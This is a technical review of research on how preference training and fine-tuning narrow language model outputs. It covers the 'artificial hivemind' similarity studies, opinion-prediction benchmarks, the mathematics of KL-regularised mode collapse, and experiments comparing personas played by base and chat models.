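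How striking these numbers are depends on the baseline. Pairs of answers picked at random from the whole collection had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Two descriptions of an iPhone case will share many words even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used responses from 43 of the original models to estimate a fairer baseline, the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The median was between 0.70 and 0.72.

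That changes how to interpret the cross-model figures. The least similar pairs of models, at 0.71, were about as similar as two different ideas for the same request, so only the pairs nearer 0.82 point to real convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues still find a hivemind effect after this correction, but it looks smaller than it did at first. Between 20% and 32% of their different-idea pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8, while Jiang and colleagues report 61% above that level even under a sampling method meant to increase variety.

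The best-known example from the original study is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers and saw two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to identify what each answer compared time to. In the data from the 43 models, 90% of the answers used a river and only 3% used weaving, so the two-cluster description was wrong, and the answers were more concentrated on one metaphor than it suggested. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this example makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

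Humans might do the same, since the river is among the oldest metaphors for time. Neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses by paying people online, but dropped them because they suspected that most came from language models.

To update the original result, they also collected new answers from 15 more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same metaphor request was 0.805, so repetition within a model has persisted into at least one newer generation of systems.

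One of their checks relates to across-input diversity, the second of the two kinds that Kirk and colleagues measured. It compared answers to different requests and found a similarity of 0.111 for pairs from the same model and 0.109 for pairs from different models. Once the subject changed, a model's own style made almost no difference that this embedding could detect. This is mildly reassuring about copies with different tasks, but a style common to all chat models would raise both numbers equally, so the comparison would miss it. Embeddings of this kind also respond far more to subject matter than to tone or judgement, so two reviewers that both tend to excuse the same kind of mistake could still score 0.11.

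Neither study compares chat models with base models in its main results, so neither shows how much of the likeness comes from post-training. Jiang and colleagues list overlapping pretraining data and training on other models' outputs among the possible causes. The comparison across families also shows that competing models have some of the traits that two copies of one model share. A study that compared only copies of one model would wrongly attribute these shared traits to their being copies.

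### Opinions

Survey questions about immigration or religion have no wrong answers, so if post-training narrows a model's answers to them, the narrowing cannot be explained as just removing errors.

Santurkar and colleagues turned American opinion polls into a test for language models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Their question set, OpinionQA, is now one of 20 in a much larger benchmark by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*. The benchmark covers surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model has to predict how a group of people divided over the options. With $P$ for the human distribution, $Q$ for the model's and $U$ for an even spread over all options, the score is in essence

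$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P, Q)}{\text{TVD}(P, U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. The best of the 45 models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8.

Hu and colleagues then looked at 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured as the entropy of the human answers on a scale from 0 (everyone agreed) to 1 (an even split). Where people largely agreed, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes/no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Above that level, tuned models scored worse than their base models.

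As people disagree more, base models' predictions get closer to the human answers and tuned models' predictions get further away. In a regression over about 208,000 predictions that controls for differences between models and between datasets, a base model's total variation distance from the human answers falls by 0.245 as human entropy rises from 0 to 1, while a tuned model's distance rises by 0.100.

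Some of the base models' advantage on divided questions probably comes from flat predictions rather than from any understanding of who disagrees and why. A guesser that always predicts 50/50 has a distance of 0.45 from people who split 95 to 5, but only 0.10 from people who split 60 to 40, so it also improves as disagreement rises, even though it knows nothing about them. Base models scored between −16 and 16 on the benchmark, not far from what an even spread would score.

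The tuned models' half is better evidence of narrowing. A model that concentrates its prediction on one option does well when people agree and badly when they don't, and the positive coefficient describes this pattern. Hu and colleagues also estimated the narrowing directly, finding that tuned models' predictions had an entropy 0.11 lower on the 0 to 1 scale. They estimate that this lowered the score by 1.7 points, while the other effects of tuning, which they attribute to better instruction-following, raised it by 6.5. Overall, tuning raised the score by 4.7 points.

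Some kinds of further training seem to avoid this loss. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments, scored 8.5, against 1.2 for its base model. It also kept the base model's strength on questions where people disagree. The ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 16.6, mostly by doing well where people agree. The outcome evidently depends on what developers train the model to imitate, as it did in the Olmo 3 experiments.

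The results by topic may indicate which opinions are lost. Even the five best models, all tuned, often did worse than an even spread of answers would on questionnaires about conspiracy theories and Machiavellian attitudes, such as a willingness to manipulate others. Hu and colleagues suspect that alignment training makes models reluctant to express such views. That is plausible, but the breakdown by topic leaves out base models, which might do no better.

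The benchmark's method limits what we can conclude from it about copies. Every prompt told the model that it was a group of people with certain shared characteristics, so its answers are not quite the ones it would give without a persona. More importantly, Hu and colleagues read a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, but asked a tuned model to estimate what percentage of the group would pick each option. Some of the 0.11 drop in entropy may come from this difference in measurement rather than from training.

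They did this because when they also read tuned models' predictions from the answer letters, the scores fell steeply for every model they tried, in many cases to far below zero. A tuned model can correctly report that a population is split when asked for percentages, while its own answers concentrate on one option. The first letter is only a rough guide to those answers, since a tuned model sometimes goes on to write a different answer from the one its first token suggested. But an organisation that polls a hundred copies gets a hundred single answers, and those come from the model's probabilities, not from the percentages it would have given if asked.

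## Why does preference training narrow outputs, and what should it do to personas?

Chat models concentrate their answers on one option even where people disagree. Preference training contributes to this because its objective can turn a slight preference among raters into a near-certain choice by the model. The same mathematics shows when two personas should become more alike or move apart.

### The objective and its optimum

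RLHF adjusts a model to earn more reward but penalises it for drifting from its starting point. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the starting model's probability of that answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the new model's probability, and $r(x, y)$ the reward. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and large if the new model often gives answers that the starting model almost never gives. The constant $\beta$ is the strength of training pressure, and a larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

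All values below follow the convention of Dierking and colleagues, who define $\beta$ as above. Many other papers multiply the penalty by $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ means weak pressure, and a value of 0.1 in those papers corresponds to $\beta = 10$ here.

The distribution that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one step. Writing the reward as $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln e^{\beta r}$ and combining it with the logarithm in the penalty turns the objective into

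$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the new model, and the second is greatest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which language model researchers later largely rediscovered. DPO has the same optimum.

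Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)} \times e^{\beta (r_1 - r_2)}$$

The odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 10. If the first earns 0.1 more reward, its share rises from 50% to 73%. A gap of 0.3 raises it to 95%, and a gap of 0.5 to 99.3%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting equivalent to $\beta = 1{,}000$ as common. At that setting, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about $10^{43}$.

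Preference training boosts a viewpoint in the same way it boosts a single answer. Dierking and colleagues show that if every answer expressing one view has a reward at least $\Delta$ higher than every answer expressing the opposite view, training multiplies the odds of the first view by at least $e^{\beta\Delta}$, no matter how many ways there are to word either view.

Without the penalty, the model would do best by giving only top-scoring answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. The penalty prevents it in a strict sense, because $e^{\beta r}$ is never zero, so every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty rules out mode collapse. This is mathematically correct, but an answer with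 a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear among a hundred copies.

### From a majority of raters to near-unanimity

Developers fit the reward model to raters' choices so that the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If a share $p$ of raters prefers it, the difference is $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this into the optimum and found that

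$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, p^{\beta}$$

Preference training raises the raters' preference to the power $\beta$. Developers reportedly tend to choose values equivalent to a $\beta$ between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the trained model would give the answer most raters prefer if the starting model gave both answers equally often.

| Raters who prefer the answer | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 100$ |
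|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The model reproduces the raters' disagreement only at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 10$, an 80% majority multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by about a million, which would make it as likely as an alternative that the starting model gave a million times as often.

Slocum and colleagues expect the same to happen to choices that nobody cares about, such as which of two synonyms to use. The table supports this only if the pressure is strong or raters have a slight but real preference. Training would leave the odds unchanged if raters were exactly indifferent, but it would also multiply even a small taste for familiar wording.

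Over-representing the majority is sometimes desirable. If 80% of raters spot a mistake and 20% miss it, a model that makes the mistake one time in five is worse than one that never makes it. In HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is probably noise. But the objective does not distinguish a rater's error from a considered minority view.

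Slocum and colleagues tested whether the objective causes narrowing by training Mistral-7B models on the same preference data with ordinary DPO and with an altered objective. The KL penalty both encourages varied answers and keeps them close to the starting model's. The researchers weighted these two effects separately in the altered objective and increased the weight on variety. The altered objective gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised sampling temperature on all nine combinations of measures they plotted. On the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, it beat ordinary DPO by 10%, but DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Because the data stayed the same, the experiment is good evidence that the objective accounts for some of the lost variety, though it doesn't show how much of the loss in a commercial model the objective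 causes.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even a model that solves this training problem perfectly will usually give little variety in its answers, so collapse does not imply poor data or a faulty algorithm. They count a distribution as diverse only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability.

When good answers earn different rewards, strong pressure to maximize reward leaves only the highest-scoring one. In one of their examples, one good answer earns 1.0, and another earns 0.75 but is about 6.7 times as common in the starting model. The two end up equally likely only when $\beta$, the weight on reward, is about 7.6. Below that, the common answer is more likely. Above it, the higher-scoring answer is more likely, and the ratio between their probabilities grows exponentially with $\beta$. The balancing value differs between pairs of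 answers, so a developer can't choose one $\beta$ that works for all of them.

When good answers earn the same reward, as in mathematics with a checker that awards 1 or 0, the exponential factor cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. At the optimum, that ratio is therefore the same as in the starting model, at any pressure. A model that began with two correct methods in a 60/40 split should keep that split. This explains why training doesn't add variety, but not why variety is lost.

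Yet GX-Chen and colleagues saw outputs narrow in this situation. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, giving full reward for either. Across several penalty strengths, in all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula does not predict this unless the starting model chose 1 almost every time.

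Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. A model learns from the answers it samples, so a common answer gets more updates than a rare one of the same quality. For two answers with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

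where $t$ is training time and $a$, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the model's current average. If two correct answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one pulls ahead, and its lead makes it grow faster still. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that a KL penalty only opposes it. Their equation leaves that penalty out, though, and with equal rewards the drift slows down as wrong answers disappear, because the average reward approaches the maximum and the advantages shrink towards zero. The formula for the optimum and this equation are compatible if the first describes where training would eventually settle and the second describes how it moves on the way.

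In a simple grid world with four equally good regions, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning almost always went to the same one, even with a bonus for varied behaviour. When Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by how often the model reached that outcome, the model covered all four regions.

In practice, training on open-ended requests can narrow outputs much less than the theory predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with a learned reward model. Its sets of answers contained an average of 4.0 distinct kinds before training and 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning, a difference well within the margin of error. Variety measured by embeddings fell by about an eighth. Training runs stop long before the optimum, so the enormous ratios in the formula indicate the direction of change but not its size.

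### When personas merge and when they separate

None of these papers covers what the formula implies for differences of opinion between personas, so the following argument is an inference from the formula. A persona prompt is part of the prompt $x$, so each persona has its own starting probabilities and its own optimum. The reward may also depend on the persona.

Suppose that on some yes/no question persona A says yes with probability 0.6 and persona B with probability 0.3. Let $\Delta r$ be the extra reward for saying yes, and suppose $\beta\Delta r = 3$ for both. Preference training then multiplies each persona's odds of saying yes by $e^3$, or about 20. A's probability of saying yes rises from 0.6 to about 0.97 and B's from 0.3 to about 0.90, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 7.

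Now suppose the reward depends on who is speaking, and favours yes for A and no for B by the same amount. A's probability of yes still rises to 0.97, but B's odds of yes fall by a factor of 20, which lowers its probability to about 0.02. The gap between the two personas grows to 95 points.

| | Yes as A | Yes as B | Within-persona variance | Between-persona variance | Agreement between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
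| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.023 | 46% |
| Same reward for both | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.062 | 0.001 | 87% |
| Reward depends on the persona | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.224 | 5% |

Each persona becomes much more repetitive in both cases. For two personas on a yes/no question, the general rule is

$$\text{log-odds gap after} = \text{log-odds gap before} + \beta(\Delta r_A - \Delta r_B)$$

A reward that ignores the persona leaves this gap unchanged. A's odds of saying yes are 3.5 times B's before training, and they are still 3.5 times B's after it, when the probabilities of yes are 0.97 for A and 0.90 for B. In practice the personas end up giving nearly the same answers, because both probabilities are close to 1, where even a large difference in odds has little effect on what a copy says.

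A persona-blind reward therefore does not always bring personas together. If persona A gives an answer 10% of the time and persona B gives it 3% of the time, multiplying the odds of that answer by 20 raises these rates to 69% and 38%, and the gap grows from 7 points to 31. Stronger pressure would nearly close the gap, since both rates exceed 99.8% at $\beta\Delta r = 10$. Personas should therefore merge most reliably on answers that were already common or under very strong pressure.

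One reward can also make personas more different in one feature of their answers and more alike in another. Suppose raters want a reviewer to criticise and a drafter to defend, but prefer a confident tone from either. Training would then push their verdicts apart and make both overconfident.

### Do real rewards depend on the persona?

Whether copies converge therefore depends largely on whether the reward favors replies that fit the persona, and the evidence suggests that ordinary reward models do this only loosely. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of dialogues that began with a profile, such as "You are Harry Potter", and differed only in the last reply. Human annotators had chosen the better reply in each pair. On the pairs that tested consistency with the role, 21 existing reward models and chat models agreed with the annotators between 39%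 and 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model that Ding and colleagues trained on role-play reached 80%, so the task can be learned.

A reward model with 65% accuracy scores the less faithful reply higher in about a third of such pairs. Training on it would strengthen a persona on some questions and weaken it on others. However, the benchmark records only which reply scored higher, while the formula depends on the size of the difference.

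Developers can make a reward depend on a persona. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), the reward model receives a description of the user and scores answers for that user. The persona there describes the user, but the same method would work for personas assigned to the model, such as a drafter or a reviewer.

Rewards for checkable tasks go to the other extreme, because a program that marks mathematics ignores who is speaking. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, provide the closest published parallel to the merging case. They show that if a persona solves a problem with probability $\mu$ before training, and training includes persona prompts, the optimum raises this to

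$$\frac{e^{\beta}\mu}{e^{\beta}\mu + 1 - \mu}$$

With $\beta = 3$, personas that succeed 60% and 30% of the time rise to 97% and 90%, exactly as in the merging example.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on school mathematics. They measured its accuracy on harder problems under 16 personas absent from the training, then divided the worst persona's accuracy by the best persona's. The ratio was 0.62 before the training, with accuracies from 28.6% to 46.0%. Ordinary training without personas raised it only to 0.68, while training with a random persona in each prompt raised it to 0.82. Both increases fit the formula, and the difference between them shows that the size of the increase depends heavily on which prompts the training contains.

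Ordinary training also slightly lowered the model's score on a separate test of staying in character, from 3.19 to 3.06, while training with mixed personas raised it to 3.41. Mixed-persona training therefore made the personas more equal in mathematical skill and more faithful to their roles, even though it rewarded only correct answers. The formula does not predict the improvement in staying in character. The experiment started from a chat model, and personas with equal accuracy may still fail on different problems.

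When the models Xiao and colleagues tested followed their personas closely, they pushed personas high in a trait and personas low in it to opposite ends of the scale. This looks like the separating case, but the study did not measure the rewards behind it.

### From the ideal optimum to real training

The formula treats each prompt separately, but real training changes weights that all prompts use. Most prompts in preference data probably carry no detailed persona, so their rewards don't directly score how the farmer or the banker would answer. How those answers change depends on how far the effect of training spreads from the default assistant, and it can spread far. Dierking and colleagues found that training a model towards one side of a value dispute also shifted its answers on held-out topics.

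This weakens both the prediction that personas will merge and the prediction that they will separate. What a model learns from training without a persona might apply to every persona, as if the reward were the same for all of them, or it might apply only to the default assistant. The formula cannot be used to predict which will happen, because it has no term for how training on one prompt changes the model's responses to another.

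The rich-get-richer drift that Sinha and colleagues describe could also drive A and B apart when training includes both personas, even if the reward doesn't depend on the persona. If yes and no earn the same reward and both beat some poor third answer, the drift favours whichever is already more likely, which is yes for A and no for B.

The starting model, $\pi_0$, is another source of error because it has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, which also narrows outputs. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) found that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the share of replies in one reassuring style rose from 27% to 70% after fine-tuning and to 78% after DPO. If fine-tuning has already given two personas the same probabilities on some question, a reward that ignores the persona leaves them identical at the optimum, however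 weak or strong the pressure.

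## Given the same personas, do copies of a base model differ more?

The theory leaves open whether post-training pushes personas together or apart, so answering the question takes experiments that give the same personas to a base model and its chat version. In every study that measured this directly, copies playing the same persona varied more on the base model. The results conflict for copies playing different personas. In one study, a chat model's personas were about three times as far apart as its base model's, while in another they were about half as far apart. The two studies sampled and scored answers differently, which probably explains much of the conflict. It is also hard to give a base model a persona, which complicates every comparison.

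### Giving a base model a persona

A base model gets its persona from a document that ends just before the character answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues used an interview transcript in which the interviewer asks about the participant's politics, the participant replies "I am a Democrat", and the interviewer then asks the survey question.

Moon and colleagues used life stories because a one-line self-description leaves most of a person unspecified. They chose base models because, in their experience, chat models gave short, evasive life stories and took only positive and helpful actions when playing a character. Their main results include no chat models for comparison. To find a narrator for each real survey respondent, they asked every story's narrator the survey's demographic questions several times and picked the one whose answers best matched the respondent.

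The life stories helped modestly. On a survey about food and biomedical issues, the average distance between Llama 3 70B's answers and human ones was 0.227 with life stories, and 0.238 and 0.254 with two kinds of short demographic description. Two random halves of the human sample were only 0.057 apart. Mixtral 8x22B, the other base model, did worse with freely generated life stories than with a short biography on two of the three surveys. When Moon and colleagues paired stories with respondents at random, Llama's distance rose to 0.270, so its answers depended at least partly on who the narrator was supposed to be.

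Kang and colleagues later argued that a short sample of a person's own dialogue, like a life story, can get a base model to portray that person. Most direct comparisons of base models with chat models, however, use personas of one line or one paragraph, which probably don't get the best results from a base model.

### Copies playing the same persona

Kang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on variation within a persona. They took conversations from five collections, cut each one off before a human's turn, and had every model write that turn eight times. The conversation so far serves as the persona. In the travel-planning collection, the prompt also included the speaker's private preferences, such as a budget or a dislike of Spanish food. The table shows the range of Vendi scores across six pairs of base and chat models. A score of 8 would mean that all eight replies were completely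 dissimilar.

| Conversations | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit threads | 6.2–6.5 | 3.3–5.1 |
| People talking to chatbots (WildChat) | 6.0–6.1 | 3.3–5.5 |
| People talking to chatbots (LMSYS) | 6.2–6.4 | 3.2–5.3 |
| Restaurant and hotel bookings | 4.9–5.1 | 2.3–3.9 |
| Travel planning | 6.3–6.5 | 2.4–4.8 |

Every chat model scored below its own base model in every collection. The table understates the gap because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before scoring, so a chat model that writes the same reply three times is scored only on the replies that differ. Some of the base models' variety must come from the same prompt fitting different people, since almost anyone could have written a few lines of a Reddit thread. That explanation is weaker for travel planning, where the prompt specifies what the speaker wants and base models were just as varied.

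Grief-Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in survey interviews. They had each model answer the same question several times as a member of the same group, then measured the share of two-word sequences that pairs of answers had in common. This share was 1.4% to 2.0% in base models and 14% to 24% in chat models, or 8 to 14 times as high. They sampled the chat models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. The measure covers only wording, so it doesn't show how much the opinions narrowed.

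Other measures pool all the speakers' replies and compare them with those of real people as a group. Kang and colleagues used MAUVE, where a score of 1 means that a model's collection of replies is indistinguishable from a human one. On Reddit, base models scored 0.96 to 0.97 and chat models 0.41 to 0.90. On restaurant and hotel bookings, the base models' advantage mostly disappeared, with scores of 0.62 to 0.71 against 0.35 to 0.75 for chat models. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary test on writing tasks in which a small Qwen3.5 base model came closer to the range of real users' behaviour than its chat version did. Pooled results mix variation within and between speakers with what all the speakers share, so they can't show whether one simulated person differs from the next.

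### Copies playing different groups

The study by Grief-Albert and colleagues is the most direct test of variation between personas. It used three matched pairs of models, Qwen3-14B and Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and 59 questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality. Each model answered as a member of each of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and upper-income people. It also answered in a seventh run with no group specified. The models answered in free text, 100 times per question and group, and a separate language model assigned each answer to one of the survey's four options.

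Six groups make 15 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared the total variation distance between the two groups in the model with the distance between the same groups of real Americans. They also used a rank correlation to compare the order of the 15 distances in the model with their order among real Americans. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical.

| Model | Distance between groups (people = 1) | Rank correlation with human distances |
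|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B, chat | 2.24 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chat | 2.01 | 0.35 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Olmo 3 32B, chat | 2.06 | 0.59 |

Base models make the groups too similar, but their chat versions overcorrect, placing the groups about three times as far apart. Post-training therefore increased variation between personas, even though it made each persona more repetitive. Base models reproduced the order of the distances better in two of the three pairs, and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models were practically tied.

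The exaggeration did not make chat models more accurate. Averaged over all seven runs, their answers were 0.37 to 0.46 away from the human ones, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 for base models. Qwen3-14B was furthest off as a very conservative American, at 0.60, where an even spread over the four options would have scored 0.24. Base models did little or no better than an even spread, which averaged 0.27. Their advantage over it was clearer on the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the options, where they beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons.

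Grief-Albert and colleagues call this task *emulation*, in which the model answers as one person at a time and its many answers form a distribution. They contrast it with *estimation*, in which the model predicts what percentage of a group would choose each option. Chat models are usually better at estimation. Qwen3-14B's chat version had an average error of 0.46 when it emulated and 0.21 when it estimated, so it predicted each group's split fairly well but did not reproduce it in its own answers. Copies at work are emulating, because each one gives a single answer.

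An example from Kang and colleagues suggests how the exaggeration could arise. In one travel-planning conversation, the simulated traveller's listed preferences included outdoor seating because of COVID. When the assistant asked how the traveller was, the human and the base model each said they were fine and thanked it, while the chat model replied that it wanted COVID-friendly places and outdoor seating. Chat models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 of the listed preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because chat models copied the wording of the list, which made their preferences easier for the annotating model to spot. Still, a model that acts out every detail of its persona will make a Democrat sound like a Democrat on every question, including those on which real Democrats and Republicans largely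 agree.

### Does repetition alone push groups apart?

Each chat persona gives nearly the same answer every time, which could inflate the distance between groups even if post-training added no information about how they differ. Suppose that real members of two groups say yes 60% and 40% of the time, a gap of 20 points, and that a base model's personas answer yes 57% and 43% of the time, a gap 0.7 times as large. Sampling the same base model at a temperature of 0.3 makes its answers more predictable without adding information about the groups. The rates become 72% and 28%, a gap of 44 points. That is 2.2 times the human gap and 3.1 times the base model's gap at normal temperature, which is close to what Grief-Albert and colleagues found in chat models.

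When both groups favour the same answer, sharpening instead shrinks the gap between them. If they say yes 90% and 80% of the time, a temperature of 0.3 turns these rates into 99.9% and 99.0%, which cuts the gap from 10 points to about 1. Low variation within groups therefore doesn't always increase the distance between them, but it does on questions where they lean different ways. A survey on economic inequality that compares Democrats with Republicans probably has many such questions.

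So sharpening could explain the size of the exaggeration, but it probably isn't the only change. It leaves each persona's most probable answer the same, and there is evidence that post-training changes that answer too. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on transcripts of psychology experiments and measured how often a model's most probable response matched the participant's. Sharpening can't affect that figure, yet chat models scored lower than base models. Sampling the base models at a low temperature and measuring the distances between their groups again would show how much sharpening explains, but Grief-Albert and colleagues don't report doing this.

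Sampling error also affects the threefold figure, and the true ratio may be higher than three. About 82% of the Qwen base model's answers were usable, leaving about 82 answers per question and group. With that many answers, two base-model personas with identical views spread over four options would be about 0.1 apart by chance, compared with about 0.03 for two chat personas that both choose the same option 90% of the time.

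A wider gap between personas doesn't guarantee that copies with different personas disagree more often. In the example, two base-model copies, one from each group, disagree 51% of the time. Suppose a chat model doubles the human gap to 40 points. If its personas say yes 70% and 30% of the time, two copies with different personas disagree 58% of the time, more than in the base model. If they say yes 95% and 55% of the time, the gap is the same but the copies disagree only 45.5% of the time. An organisation that relies on disagreement would need to measure it directly, because total variation distance doesn't show whether both personas lean towards the same answer.

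### Copies playing individuals from one country

A large comparison suggests the opposite. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) used 10,000 answers that people in 12 countries had given to six World Values Survey questions. Ziaei turned each respondent into a persona of about 60 words, which gave the person's age, sex, country, religion, and how traditional and how trusting they were. A model read the persona and the question and returned one number on the answer scale. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers, then averaged these ratios. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers for a country are as spread out as the real ones.

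Ziaei always took the most probable answer, so all of the spread comes from differences between personas. The models share one base, Llama 3.1 70B.

| Model | Spread (people = 1) | Exact answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |
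| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.71 | 50.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning halved the variation between personas, and the later stages barely changed it. Fine-tuning similarly caused most of the narrowing in Olmo 3's Think line. However, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that variation between personas increased.

Part of the contradiction arises because Ziaei took only each model's most probable answer, which exaggerates a base model's slight preferences. A base model might give one persona probabilities of 28%, 24%, 24% and 24% for four options, and another persona 24%, 24%, 24% and 28%. Under ordinary sampling, the two personas would be almost indistinguishable, with a total variation distance of 0.04. Taking only the most probable answer would put them at opposite ends of the scale every time. The method changes a chat model's answers less, because a chat model already puts most of its probability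 on one answer. When Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1 for a version of Tulu 3 trained further on the survey, only 3.7% of its answers changed. Ziaei did not run this test on the base model, whose figure of 1.22 could be very different under ordinary sampling.

Another reason to distrust the 1.22 is that some of the base model's extra spread is likely a reaction to incidental wording in the personas. A 60-word persona leaves much about a person's views open, so a good forecaster who gives each persona its most likely answer will usually produce less spread than real people show. The base model produced more, but it was no better than its chat versions at matching individuals, and its average error was larger, at 1.12 points on the scale compared with 0.92 to 0.95. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than any of the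 five models. The base model's answers did add up to the most realistic national distributions of any model Ziaei tested, though its answers for individuals were often wrong.

The measures differ as well. If one chat persona always answers 2 on a four-point scale and another always answers 3, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, but the standard deviation of their answers is only 0.5. So chat personas can give distinct answers that are still close together on the scale.

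Both findings could also be true, each for a different kind of persona. Four of the six groups in the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues were political labels, and the questions concerned economic inequality. Ziaei's personas within a country differed in a mix of milder traits. A chat model may have a separate stereotype for each familiar label and give nearly the same answer for everyone with that label, which would make groups differ more and individuals within a group differ less. If so, a sceptical reviewer and an enthusiastic one would differ a good deal on questions related to their labels, while ten sceptics with different biographies would mostly give the same answers. Neither study tested this, since neither measured both groups and individuals in the same models.

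### Word associations, and a base model that dropped out

Murthy and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about base models, although they are often cited as evidence that alignment makes simulated people more alike. They compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. In one task, each simulated person picked the colour they most associate with each of 199 words. On their measure of individuality, which compares one person's two picks with the picks of different people, real people score 15.82, and every model scored well below that. Preference training lowered the score by a further 0.495 in a regression that allowed for differences between model families. The effect is statistically clear but seems small compared with the gap between models and people.

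In the other task, people and models judged which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method estimated the probability that the population held more than one version of a concept. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Preference training lowered the models' probability by 0.079. Unlike people, most models did not show more diversity about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues suspect this is because alignment targets political subjects.

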